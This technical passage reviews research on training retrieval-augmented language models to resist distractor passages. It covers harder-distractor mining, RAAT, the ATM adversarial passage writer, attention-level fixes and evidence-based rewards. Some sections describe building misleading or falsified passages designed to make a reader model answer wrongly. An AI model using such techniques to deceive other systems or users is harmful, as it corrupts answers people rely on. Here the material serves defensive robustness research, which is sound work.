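The choice of retriever during training also mattered. A reader trained on a mixture of BM25 and e5 results did best with all four retrievers tested, including two that had supplied no training data. Readers trained on one retriever's results transferred better to retrievers of similar strength, so they had probably learned to handle that retriever's typical mistakes.

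### Finding and writing harder distractors

A search for a well-covered fact may return mostly gold passages, leaving few distractors to train on. Amiraz and colleagues therefore looked for other sources of distractors and scored every candidate by its distracting effect.

One source is answer-skewed retrieval, which searches for passages that match the question but not its answer. It subtracts the answer's vector from the question's before searching:

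E(q, a) = E_Q(q) − λ · E_D(a)

Here E_Q and E_D are the retriever's encoders for questions and passages, a is the correct answer, and λ sets how strongly to avoid it. A passage d then gets the score

E_Q(q) · E_D(d) − λ · E_D(a) · E_D(d)

which is its match with the question minus λ times its match with the answer. The invented figures below show how λ changes the ranking for the film question.

| Passage | Match with question | Match with answer | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
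|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gold passage | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Nelson's songs in other films | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.33 | −0.09 |
| History of Android | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

With λ at 0.5, the gold passage still ranks first. At 1, the passage about other films ranks above it. At 2, the penalty is so strong that an unrelated passage ranks first. The researchers saw the same pattern in their tests. Searching with λ at 0.5 returned almost the same passages as an ordinary search, while searching with λ at 2 returned passages with an average distracting effect of only 0.08, so they used 1. They also tried removing only the part of the question's vector that points in the answer's direction, and got similar results.

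For the question "When was the first airbag put in a car?", answer-skewed retrieval followed by reranking found a passage about the 1987 Porsche 944 Turbo, the first car with driver and passenger airbags as standard. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 1987 even with the gold passage in its prompt, although the correct answer is the 1970s.

The other source is a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote four types of passage by imitating examples in its prompt. The examples below are for a question about which city has the Petronas Towers (Kuala Lumpur).

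| Type | What the example passage contains |
|---|---|
| On-topic | A travel agency that is good at getting tickets for the towers has its main offices in Rome |
| Hypothetical | Planners considered Petaling Jaya, another Malaysian city, as a site |
| Negated | Petaling Jaya has many attractions but is not home to the towers |
| Hedged | Selena Gomez, who is not entirely sure, names Petaling Jaya in a trivia game |

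The types overlap in practice. Claude wrote the *Smokey* passage when prompted for a hedged passage, but it reads more like a denial.

Hedged passages were the most distracting of the four types on average, and on-topic passages were the least. The first wrong result from an ordinary search with a reranker was the most distracting candidate more often than the passage from any other method. But for about 48% of the questions, another method found a more distracting passage. Answer-skewed retrieval produced less distracting passages than ordinary retrieval on average, so its value is in finding passages that the ordinary search misses.

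### Fine-tuning on 800 questions

Amiraz and colleagues then tested whether these passages make better training data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions from Natural Questions, with five passages each, in three versions:

- Retrieved: the top five from the retriever.
- Reranked: the top five after reranking.
- Hard: for half the questions, one gold passage and the four most distracting passages from all the methods. For the other half, the five most distracting passages and no gold one.

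They built the test prompts in the same three ways, from other questions in Natural Questions and from three datasets they had not used in training. The table compares readers trained on retrieved lists with readers trained on hard lists. WebQuestions is another set of real search queries.

| Reader and test set | Ungrounded, retrieved | Ungrounded, hard | Grounded, retrieved | Grounded, hard | Overall, retrieved | Overall, hard |
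|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Natural Questions | 13.3 | 21.4 | 57.1 | 55.6 | 40.7 | 42.8 |
| 3B, PopQA | 8.8 | 14.9 | 62.6 | 63.6 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| 3B, TriviaQA | 36.9 | 54.1 | 79.4 | 82.3 | 67.6 | 74.5 |
| 3B, WebQuestions | 20.7 | 35.0 | 55.1 | 58.7 | 42.1 | 49.7 |
| 8B, Natural Questions | 21.0 | 32.0 | 62.4 | 59.8 | 46.9 | 49.4 |
| 8B, PopQA | 16.6 | 21.6 | 73.2 | 71.2 | 49.5 | 50.4 |
| 8B, TriviaQA | 56.8 | 68.9 | 87.1 | 87.0 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
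| 8B, WebQuestions | 28.4 | 36.8 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 48.0 | 51.0 |

Hard training raised overall accuracy in every row, but mostly by raising accuracy on ungrounded questions, where a correct reply has to come from stored knowledge or a guess. For the 8B reader on Natural Questions, about 37% of the test was ungrounded. Accuracy on those questions rose 11 points, which added 4.1 points to the overall score. Accuracy on grounded questions fell 2.6 points, which subtracted 1.6 and left a net gain of 2.5. Most of the gain therefore comes from the reader answering from memory more often when the passages are bad. The smaller reader's results are better evidence of improved reading, since its grounded accuracy rose on all three datasets that were new to it.

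The result also depends on the mix of test prompts. The next table splits the 8B reader's overall accuracy by how the researchers built the prompt.

| Test set and prompt | Trained on retrieved lists | Trained on hard lists |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, retrieved | 54.9 | 51.8 |
| Natural Questions, reranked | 54.4 | 50.8 |
| Natural Questions, hard | 39.1 | 47.6 |
| PopQA, retrieved | 54.1 | 52.4 |
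| PopQA, reranked | 57.4 | 54.8 |
| PopQA, hard | 42.3 | 46.7 |
| TriviaQA, retrieved | 84.3 | 83.6 |
| TriviaQA, reranked | 87.1 | 85.8 |
| TriviaQA, hard | 71.5 | 79.2 |

Training on hard distractors made this reader less accurate with ordinary search results, with or without reranking. The reader improved only on prompts built like its training data. Its accuracy with ordinary results also fell slightly on WebQuestions.

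The detailed scores for Natural Questions match the published totals only if about half the test prompts were hard, although the paper describes the test as a balanced mixture, which would make a third of them hard. With equal thirds, hard training would have raised accuracy from 49.5% to 50.1%, a gain of 0.6 points instead of 2.5. By the same calculation, hard training improves accuracy on Natural Questions only if more than about 28% of a system's prompts resemble the hard ones. The hard test prompts also contain passages that Claude wrote from the same instructions used for the training passages, so the reader model may partly have learned to recognise their style.

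These results show some real resistance to distractors. On hard prompts with a gold passage, the 8B reader's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 54.7% to 57.6%, but on retrieved lists with a gold passage it fell from 66.9% to 61.1%. The gap between the two kinds of prompt shrank by 8.7 points, and two thirds of that came from the drop on retrieved lists.

The hard training set has more misleading distractors than the others, and far more of its prompts lack a gold passage. Half of the hard prompts lack one by design, compared with only about a fifth of the retrieved lists for Natural Questions, judging by the test scores. The reranked lists help to separate these two differences, because they also have more misleading distractors than the retrieved lists but include a gold passage about as often. Training on reranked instead of retrieved lists changed overall accuracy by between −2.9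 and +1.7 points across the eight comparisons. The share of prompts without a gold passage may therefore explain much of the effect of hard training. A direct test would keep that share fixed and vary only the distractors.

### When answering from memory is safe

The prompt in this experiment gave the reader no option to decline. If a system must always answer, hard training is an improvement on ungrounded questions, since 32% correct is better than 21%. If it may decline, the comparison changes. Suppose a correct answer is worth g, a wrong one costs c, and declining is worth nothing. Answering from memory pays off when the chance m of being right satisfies

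m > c / (g + c)

If g and c are equal, the reader must be right more than half the time for answering to score better than declining. After hard training, the 8B reader answered 68.9% of ungrounded questions correctly on TriviaQA, but no more than half on Natural Questions, PopQA and WebQuestions. On 100 ungrounded questions from Natural Questions, it would score −36, compared with −58 after ordinary training and 0 if it always declined.

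Training a reader to answer even when the search returns only distractors can help a trivia assistant, because its questions concern well-known facts that seldom change. This training is unsafe when the answer is private. If an employee asks how much parental leave the company offers, and the search returns only a foreign office's policy, the reader has no stored knowledge of the right figure and may give one typical of other companies.

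Recently changed facts can cause errors even when the search finds a correct passage. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) builds misleading passages by replacing the answer in a gold passage with a plausible wrong one. The reader can't detect the change by careful reading, as it could with the *Smokey* passage, so it has to rely on its memory or on other passages. A correct passage naming a newly appointed chief executive looks just like an altered one. If a developer trains a reader to reject altered passages in favour of what it remembers, the reader may also reject correct updates. The tests by Amiraz and colleagues would not reveal this problem, because they use fixed reference answers and a copy of Wikipedia from 2018.

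For private or changing facts, a safer target for a prompt without evidence is "I don't know". Instructing a reader to decline may not be enough. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* found that this fails with small untrained readers. *RA-DIT* (2023) included training questions whose passages did not contain the answer, with "I don't know" as the target, and the reader then tended to reply that way when the retriever returned a wrong passage. Such examples seem essential. When Sun and colleagues left out the training questions that neither the passages nor the model's memory could answer, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined fell from 65.0% to zero.

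Teaching a reader to decline can lower its answer accuracy. In the same experiment, leaving those questions out raised accuracy on answerable questions from 63.7% to 73.3%. On *DeclineCraft*, training with Trust-Align cut a 7B model's answer accuracy from 57.9% to 24.5%.

A developer can limit both problems by choosing the target separately for each training question. If the question asks for a public, stable fact that the reader already knows, the target can be the answer even when every passage is a distractor. For other questions, the target should be "I don't know" when the prompt contains no evidence. The developer should test what the reader knows by giving it the question without passages, because *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that models judge the limits of their knowledge fairly well without passages but become overconfident when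 given misleading ones.

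## Training objectives that penalise distraction

Besides training the reader on harder distractors, a developer can keep the same passages and change the objective, the quantity that training minimises or maximises. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning treats each prompt separately, so its loss doesn't compare the reader's performance with and without a distractor. Some methods add that comparison, while others change the reader's internal computation or reward it for identifying the right evidence.

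### RAAT: several versions of the same prompt

Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, introduced an early method of this kind, RAAT, for Llama-2-7B. It builds four prompts for each training question. One has the gold passage alone. The others add an on-topic passage without the answer, a random passage, or a passage with false information. The reader's loss on the correct answer is L_max for the prompt where it does worst and L_min for the one where it does best. Training lowers

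loss = L_max + w(L_max − L_min)²

where w sets the strength of the penalty. Take three prompts with invented losses of 0.4 for the gold passage alone, 0.7 with a random passage added and 1.2 with the *Smokey* passage added. If w is 0.5, the total is 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8² = 1.52. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts would lower their average, 0.77, and give each prompt equal weight. RAAT gives the *Smokey* prompt a weight of 1.8 at this step and the random one a weight of zero.

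The gold-only prompt gets a weight of −0.8, so the formula, as written, favours making the reader worse on that prompt. If the loss on it rose from 0.4 to 0.6, the total would fall from 1.52 to 1.38. The L_max term limits this effect, because the total can't fall below the worst loss. Robustness gains can similarly come from lower accuracy without distractors.

Fang and colleagues describe the squared gap as a way to reduce the variance between the losses. A penalty on the variance itself would depend on the losses for all the prompts. In the example, lowering the middle loss from 0.7 to 0.4 would raise the variance from 0.11 to 0.14, so this penalty would increase even though the reader had improved. RAAT's gap would stay the same. Both penalties measure how much the losses differ, so a reader that does equally badly on every prompt has no penalty.

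RAAT also trains the reader, through a small extra layer, to classify each prompt as one of the four types. This second task encourages the reader to represent the kind of noise internally.

The researchers tested RAAT on the same three kinds of noise used in training, so their results don't show whether it works on other kinds. *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training* later compared it with simpler training.

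### ATM: training against a passage writer

RAAT's distractors stay fixed while the reader improves. *ATM* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a second model, the attacker, to write new ones. The attacker, based on Mistral-7B, takes a question and a retrieved passage and writes a similar but misleading one. The system adds several of these to the retrieved list and shuffles it.

A fabricated passage scores well if it leads the reader model to assign the correct answer a high perplexity, meaning a low probability. If the model gives each token of the answer a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and at 0.05 it is 20. For each question, the researchers take the passages that produce the highest and lowest perplexity and train the attacker to write more like the first. They do this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs.

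The reader, Llama-2-7B-Chat, then trains on the attacked list D′ with the loss

loss = −log p(a | q, D′) + α · Σ_t KL( p_t(· | D) ‖ p_t(· | D′) )

Here a is the correct answer, D is the original list, and p_t is the reader's distribution over the next token at step t. The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The second penalises any change in the reader's predictions caused by the fabricated passages. If the reader assigns the right token a probability of 0.8 with the original list and 0.5 with the attacked one, and only one other token is possible, the divergence at that step is 0.19. RAAT's penalty compares only the probability of the correct answer, while this one also compares the probabilities of the other tokens.

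The attacker and reader take turns for up to three rounds. The table shows exact match on prompts with five retrieved and five fabricated passages.

| Reader | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, untrained | 23.6 | 29.6 | 8.5 |
| RetRobust (13B) | 47.3 | 58.4 | 38.1 |
| RAAT (7B) | 48.1 | 60.6 | 45.1 |
| ATM (7B), before the attacker's first round | 46.3 | 57.8 | 44.9 |
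| ATM (7B), after two rounds | 54.2 | 59.8 | 47.3 |
| ATM (7B), after three rounds | 53.7 | 58.2 | 47.4 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained model comes before adversarial training begins, and some of it probably comes from learning the answer format. The first two adversarial rounds add 8 points on Natural Questions and about 2 on the other two datasets. The comparison doesn't include a reader trained for the same number of rounds against a fixed attacker, so it is unclear how much the attacker's improvement contributes.

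Mixtral-8x7B wrote the fabricated test passages. ATM's reader had not trained on passages from that model, but it had trained on similar fabrications, so the test suits ATM better than RetRobust, which had trained on real search results and random passages. RAAT and ATM are now mainly of historical interest, since these results come from a 2023 model.

### Whether a small model can filter noise

RAAT and ATM don't change the reader's architecture. Liu, Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* that the architecture is part of the problem. They claim that small retrievers and rerankers can't filter noise reliably, and that ordinary fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a large reader to do it.

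One example is "Alice and Bob are running, Bob is exhausted. How does Bob feel?" To recognise "exhausted" as useful, a model has to connect it with both its subject, Bob, and the question about Bob's feelings, which involves at least three tokens. Attention, the operation that moves information between tokens in a transformer, compares only two tokens at a time. A model can combine these comparisons over several layers, so the issue is how many layers it needs.

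Liu and colleagues prove a limit for one layer. Their proof imagines two people, one holding the passage and one the question, who have to exchange enough bits to find a match. A single layer can carry only a limited number of bits, which depends on the length m of its vectors, the precision p of each number and the number H of attention heads (units that each compute attention separately). The theorem is that no single layer can judge relevance correctly if

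m · p · H ≤ c · n · h / log log n

where n is the length of the passage, h is the information needed about each token and c is an unspecified constant.

The theorem applies only to a layer that must be right for every possible input, so it doesn't rule out one that is right 95% of the time. The proof uses a hard case in which the question is as long as the passage, while a real question may have ten words. The limit is also loose at ordinary lengths. With 200 tokens each for the question and passage, and ignoring the constant, it would rule out a layer with 12 heads and 768 16-bit numbers only if judging relevance took more than a thousand bits per token.

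Real rerankers have many layers, so the researchers rely on an unproven conjecture that a transformer of any depth needs some resource, such as depth, vector length or precision, to grow as a power of the input length. From this they conclude that a limited number of layers can't solve the problem. The one-layer theorem is a reason to expect shallow models to struggle, but it doesn't show that a 12-layer reranker must fail. Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't give the number of layers needed for a passage of a given length.

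### Changing how fine-tuning adjusts attention

Liu and colleagues' second theorem concerns the reader. An attention head gives each pair of tokens a score and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Fine-tuning adds an adjustment u to each score. The ideal result, as they define it, is zero attention to noise and unchanged proportions among the relevant tokens. They show that to come within a fraction ε of this ideal, the adjustments to the relevant tokens' scores can differ by at most about ln(1/(1 − ε)), or 0.05 when ε is 5%. Training must therefore sharply lower the scores of noise tokens while changing the scores of all the relevant tokens by almost the same amount.

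This is a condition for success, and the theorem leaves open whether ordinary fine-tuning can meet it. The theorem also assumes that the original attention to relevant tokens was already the best possible. The researchers acknowledge that training might find a better pattern, or use some heads to filter and others to reason. They argue less formally that filtering and reasoning interfere with each other, and that fine-tuning can't change existing heads enough without making the model forget other skills.

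Their method passes each adjustment through a function g before adding it to the score:

g(u) = max(ξ · tanh u, u) if u ≥ 0, and min(ξ · tanh u, u) if u < 0

The tanh function rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1, and ξ sets the adjustment's maximum size. Suppose ξ is 5, two relevant tokens have adjustments of 2 and 3, and a noise token has an adjustment of −1. The function changes these to 4.82, 4.98 and −3.81. The gap between the relevant tokens shrinks from 1 to 0.16, while the gap between the noise token and the nearer relevant token grows from 3 to 8.6. If those last two tokens had equal original scores, the relevant one would get about 5,600 times as much attention as the noise token, instead of 20 times.

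The function g only amplifies a distinction already learned in training. If the reader's adjustments favour the *Smokey* passage, g will make that passage more prominent.

The researchers trained three readers on gold passages mixed with three wrong results from a dense retriever. They compared the method with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. The table shows accuracy averaged over Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and ASQA. In the second test, the prompt contains the retriever's top five passages, whether or not they include the answer.

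| Reader and test prompt | Untrained | LoRA | LoRA with g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, gold and distractors | 52.3 | 72.4 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gold and distractors | 59.8 | 70.9 | 72.3 |
| Mistral-7B, gold and distractors | 58.4 | 72.3 | 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, top five | 24.7 | 40.7 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, top five | 23.2 | 36.6 | 39.1 |
| Mistral-7B, top five | 31.5 | 44.1 | 45.7 |

Ordinary fine-tuning brings most of the improvement. Adding g raises scores by another 1.4 to 2.6 points, and by about two points when the researchers train all the reader's parameters instead of using LoRA. The gain is consistent, but we can't calculate a robustness gain without scores for the gold passages alone. The distractors in both tests are the same retriever's mistakes, so neither tests the method on an unfamiliar kind of noise.

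Placing the question before the passages is a simpler change, and it helped untrained readers more. A language model processes text in order, so it can't take the question into account while processing the passages if the question comes last. Moving the question first raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 46.7% to 52.4% and GPT-4o's from 56.3% to 61.2%, although Qwen2.5-7B's did not change. Lee and colleagues, whose distractors often exceeded 12,000 tokens, recommend the opposite order because models seemed to lose track of a question placed before so much text, so a developer should probably test both orders.

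### What distraction changes inside the reader

Liu and colleagues start from how attention ought to behave, whereas *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines how irrelevant text affects it in five open models. In one example, putting "Computers are useful" before the prompt "The capital of Germany is" lowers the model's raw score for "Berlin" by 1.1. A longer sentence about computers lowers it by 2.3, even though neither sentence suggests another city.

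The model seems to keep its information about Germany, since the associations the researchers measured at that word stay almost unchanged. The middle-layer heads that search for an answer of the right type also attend little to the sentence about computers. But other heads copy words from that sentence to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token.

They then searched for heads that attend to the irrelevant text and also contribute less to the correct answer, which they call intrusion heads. Text about computers makes these heads promote words related to computers, but this has almost no direct effect on the score for "Berlin". That score falls mainly because the heads pass on less from the question. A head's attention adds up to 1, so attention to the irrelevant text leaves less for the rest of the prompt.

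This suggests a repair that needs no training, which is to block these heads from reading the context when the model predicts the next token. If U is the part of a head's output that comes from outside the context, and a is the share of attention that the context received, then

output after blocking = U / (1 − a)

With a = 0.4, the context's contribution disappears and the rest grows by 67%.

Kukreja and colleagues chose about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, using factual prompts with unrelated text in front. They left out heads that the model needs to read useful evidence. They then applied the block to the same heads in four base models on four other tasks.

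| Task and distractors | Share of lost accuracy recovered, ten heads blocked | Twenty heads blocked | State copied from a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic, irrelevant quantities (GSM-DC) | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| School arithmetic, one irrelevant sentence (GSM-IC) | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA, extra Wikipedia paragraphs | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA, extra abstracts | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |

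Blocking twenty heads recovers less because some of them also attend to useful evidence. In the last column, the researchers replaced the model's internal state at the end of the prompt with its state from a run without distractors. The result shows that nearly all the damage passes through that one position, but a working system couldn't use this method because it requires knowing which text to remove.

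This is good evidence of transfer to unfamiliar noise, because the researchers selected the heads with unrelated text and tested them with on-topic distractors as well. However, their analysis of the mechanism covers context that offers no competing answer, so it may not explain errors like the one the *Smokey* passage causes. A developer also has to specify which part of the prompt is context, and the block makes the selected heads ignore all of it, relevant or not.

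*SCoNE* (Kim and Park, 2026) strengthens a different part of the reader instead of blocking it. After attention, each layer of a transformer processes every token with a feed-forward network, whose units are called neurons. SCoNE amplifies five of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3-8B.

Kim and Park found these neurons by giving the reader 100 HotpotQA questions, each with two gold passages and eight distractors. For each neuron, they estimated how much its response to the passages raised the probability of the correct answer. They also measured how much this contribution varied between questions, because a neuron that responds equally to any text can't help distinguish passages. They selected the five neurons that most often ranked in the top 50 on both measures and multiplied their weights by seven. Amplifying five random neurons made almost no difference.

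On seven question sets with ordinary retrieved passages, average accuracy measured by substring match rose from 55.1% to 58.9% with Llama-3-8B and from 54.8% to 55.7% with Qwen2.5-7B. When GPT-5-mini judged Llama's answers on three of the sets, the gains were less than half as large, at 1.7 points instead of 3.6 on Natural Questions, 0.9 instead of 3.0 on the science set SciQ, and 2.3 instead of 5.7 on HotpotQA. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from longer answers that happen to contain the reference answer.

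We can calculate the robustness gain with a controlled test on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. Each prompt contains both gold passages and eight distractors.

| Position of gold passages | Plain RAG, no distractors | Eight distractors | Loss | SCoNE, no distractors | Eight distractors | Loss | Robustness gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 81.0 | 77.4 | 3.6 | 84.2 | 81.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Shuffled | 81.0 | 75.2 | 5.8 | 84.2 | 80.5 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
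| Last | 81.0 | 75.7 | 5.3 | 84.2 | 81.6 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

With shuffled passages, accuracy rises by 5.3 points when distractors are present and by 3.2 points when they are absent, so most of the improvement is better use of evidence in general. This test uses the same dataset and kind of distractor as the search for neurons. The seven question sets are a broader test because their passages come from an ordinary search, but they don't isolate a new kind of noise.

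The two studies are reasonably compatible. Intrusion heads take attention away from the question, and SCoNE's neurons seem to respond to evidence. In four of the five neurons, activity with one gold passage and one distractor fell between the levels for two gold passages and for two distractors. But the difference is small. The most active neuron averaged 6.8 with two gold passages and 5.9 with two distractors, so it would be a poor detector on its own. The choice of neurons is also somewhat sensitive to the number of questions used to select them. Using 1,000 questions instead of 100 changed two of the five and lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 66.4% to 64.6%.

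### Rewarding the evidence as well as the answer

Supervised fine-tuning needs a written answer for the reader to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the reader writes its own answers, a rule or another model gives each one a reward, and training makes the high-reward answers more probable. LDAR's training does the same with bands of passages. A popular version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the reader answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of four answers earn 1 and the others 0, the average is 0.5, so training makes the first two more probable and the others less probable. If all four earn the same reward, the reader learns nothing from that question.

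A reward based only on the final answer is the same whether the model read the evidence well or got lucky. Suppose Falcon answers the film question four times. One response quotes the gold passage and names *Honeysuckle Rose*, another names it from memory, and two name *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The first two earn one point each. If identifying the right evidence earns another point, the rewards become 2, 1, 0 and 0, and training reinforces the response based on the gold passage most. A response that quotes the right passage but draws the wrong conclusion would also earn the point for evidence.

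Lee and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward in *Lost in the Noise*. Their evidence reward, RARE, trains the reader to copy or paraphrase useful information between special markers while it reasons, and a judge model checks the marked text against a reference. They trained three models on questions with random documents, unrelated chat histories and distractors written to fit the question. For supervised fine-tuning, the targets contained both the answer and the useful information.

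The next table shows results with hard distractors. Most of the eleven tests in their benchmark, NoisyBench, don't involve retrieval, so the table gives a plain average of the three RAG tests as well as the overall average across all eleven.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, all tests | RAG tests | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, all tests | RAG tests | Qwen3-30B-A3B, all tests | RAG tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
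| None | 24.6 | 26.5 | 6.3 | 18.4 | 41.6 | 48.3 |
| None, with a better prompt | 25.0 | 27.7 | 14.4 | 17.1 | 42.2 | 52.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 18.4 | 14.7 | 16.5 | 27.5 | 30.4 |
| Reward for the answer | 31.5 | 27.4 | 23.4 | 36.1 | 42.3 | 51.4 |
| Reward for answer and evidence | 33.4 | 29.7 | 25.6 | 32.7 | 44.4 | 53.2 |

The evidence reward gives the best overall average for every model, about two points higher than rewarding the answer alone. Its effect on the RAG tests is less consistent, with gains of 2.3 and 1.8 points for the two Qwen models but a loss of 3.4 for the Llama model. For the largest model, it beats the better prompt by only 0.4 points.

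The overall averages can also exaggerate changes because they are harmonic means, so a single very low score pulls them down sharply. For the Llama model, accuracy on a simulated retail service task rose from 0.8% without training to 7.2% with the evidence reward. That change alone would lift the average from 6.3 to 17.4. The paper's average of 55.5 for Qwen3-4B with random documents, after training with both rewards, appears to be an error, since the model's eleven scores give 44.6. This is still well above the 38.1 for rewarding the answer alone.

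Lee and colleagues report that the evidence reward reduced the share of reasoning that followed distractors, which supports their explanation. It also improved accuracy without distractors, so part of the gain is general. They trained and tested on the same three types of noise but took the texts from different sources, so the results cover unfamiliar distractors but not unfamiliar types. For example, a model wrote the hard distractors used in training, while those in the RAG tests came from the original benchmarks.

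Huang, Madala and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Distractor Documents in Multi-Hop QA with Reinforcement and Curriculum Learning*, also reward evidence, but with a simple rule. The reader must name the passages that support its answer. A correct answer earns 5 points, and the citations earn

5 × (share of gold passages cited) − 2 × (number of wrong citations)

For a question with two gold passages, citing both and one distractor earns 3 points. Citing every passage in a list of ten would earn −11, so the reader can't score well by citing everything. Following the required format earns a smaller reward.

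The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,000 questions from each of three multi-step datasets. One version of the training data included the full set of distractors with every question. The other included the full set with half the questions and at most one distractor with the rest. The table shows answer F1 and the loss from distraction calculated from it.

| Test set and training | Gold only | With distractors | Loss |
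|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, untrained | 67.9 | 60.7 | 7.3 |
| HotpotQA, full set | 74.3 | 66.0 | 8.2 |
| HotpotQA, half and half | 76.2 | 68.9 | 7.3 |
| MuSiQue, untrained | 41.2 | 25.9 | 15.3 |
| MuSiQue, full set | 54.6 | 40.9 | 13.7 |
| MuSiQue, half and half | 65.1 | 47.2 | 17.9 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, untrained | 70.3 | 48.7 | 21.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, full set | 71.8 | 68.0 | 3.8 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, half and half | 75.1 | 70.8 | 4.3 |

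Mixing in easier prompts produced the most accurate reader on all three datasets, both with and without distractors. Huang and colleagues suggest that the reader learns to cite from the easy prompts before it has to search a long list. But robustness improved greatly only on 2WikiMultihopQA. On MuSiQue, the model trained on the half-and-half mix was far more accurate than the untrained model, but distractors lowered its score by 2.6 points more. With 19,900 training questions instead of 5,000, the drop shrank to 14.7 points, about the same as without training.

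Much of the improvement does not depend on rewarding evidence. On MuSiQue with distractors, rewarding only the format raised the half-and-half version's score from 25.9 to 41.3, and adding the answer and citation rewards together raised it another 5.9 points. The researchers did not test the answer reward without the citation reward, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of rewarding evidence.

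Supervised fine-tuning also did better here than in Lee and colleagues' study. Huang and colleagues had the untrained reader answer each question eight times and fine-tuned it on the correct responses. With the full set of distractors, this gave a higher answer F1 on MuSiQue than reinforcement learning (42.8 against 40.9) and better citations. A reader may lose less of its existing ability when it is trained on its own correct answers, which would explain part of the difference between the studies. But with the half-and-half data, fine-tuning reached an F1 of only 26.4, because the researchers could collect few correct responses to the hardest prompts.

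All these prompts contained every gold passage, and the test distractors were of the same kind as those in training. A reader trained this way has no training examples in which it should cite nothing. Huang and colleagues suggest adding such prompts, with "unanswerable" as the correct response.

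## Whether the gains hold for stronger models and harder noise

Most of the trained readers described so far have 13 billion parameters or fewer, and many date from 2023 or 2024. A developer with a stronger model may not need the same training. A reader that handles ordinary search results may still fail on passages that are harder to reject or have been deliberately falsified.

### Simple training for a stronger reader

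In *Revisiting Robust RAG* (which also appeared as *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training*), Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of training a reader. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and the newer Llama-3-8B for four question sets: Natural Questions, WebQuestions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Each test prompt contained the top five Wikipedia passages from Contriever, an ordinary dense retriever.

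Six of the methods differ only in which passage accompanies each training question. The other two, RAAT and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), change the loss. IRM penalises the variance between prompts. The table gives average exact match.

| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.21 | 34.78 |
| Gold passage, leaving out questions without one | 35.62 | 41.36 |
| Gold passage, or the top result if there is none | 39.34 | 46.01 |
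| Top retrieved passage | 41.66 | 49.15 |
| Random passage from the retrieved list | 41.07 | 48.30 |
| Passage retrieved for another question | 39.82 | 45.87 |
| RetRobust's mixture | 40.74 | 47.82 |
| RAAT | 40.64 | 44.31 |
| IRM | 46.72 | 46.86 |

Fine-tuning still helps Llama-3, as training on the top retrieved passage raises the average by 14.4 points. The more elaborate methods score lower than training on the top passage, RetRobust's mixture by 1.3 points, IRM by 2.3 and RAAT by 4.8.

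Llama-2's untrained score of 2.21 probably reflects answer format as well as noise. Its average F1 is 14.08, and on WebQuestions it has an F1 of 13.08 but no exact matches. Ding and colleagues describe the score's rise after training as greater resilience to noise, but much of it could come from the model learning to give short answers.

Some of Llama-3's improvement is also specific to each question set rather than a general skill at handling noisy passages. After training on HotpotQA's top passages, it scored 34.3% on Natural Questions, compared with 44.4% after training on Natural Questions itself and 30.0% without training. The corresponding scores on WebQuestions were 30.2%, 54.7% and 27.0%. Training on HotpotQA worked as well as training on the test set's own questions only for TriviaQA.

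### How much the choice of method matters

The paper argues that the choice of method matters less for stronger models. Its row of differences is hard to use as evidence because the percentages aren't all calculated the same way. Measured in points, the gap between the best and worst of the trained readers falls from 11.1 for Llama-2 to 7.8 for Llama-3.

That fall comes from IRM losing its lead. IRM's average barely changes between the two models, while every other method's rises by 3.7 to 7.5 points. Among the six methods that only choose passages, the gap instead grows from 6.0 points to 7.8. IRM's lead with Llama-2 was also less reliable than it looks, because much of it comes from WebQuestions, which has only 278 test questions but counts for a quarter of the average. Without WebQuestions, the lead over the next-best method shrinks from 5.1 points to 2.1.

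The small test set also makes close comparisons unreliable. The 0.85-point difference between training Llama-3 on top passages and on random ones could easily be due to chance.

The gap between methods was also small for other models, at 3.8 points for the older Qwen1.5-7B and 2.9 for Qwen2.5-7B. With larger readers, the researchers compared four ways of choosing passages, and on Natural Questions the best and worst differed by 2.3 points for Llama-3-70B and 1.1 for Qwen2.5-72B. They conclude that small readers learn more from gold passages and large ones from random passages. This rule is weak, because Llama-3-70B scored higher by exact match after training on gold passages on both sets tested.

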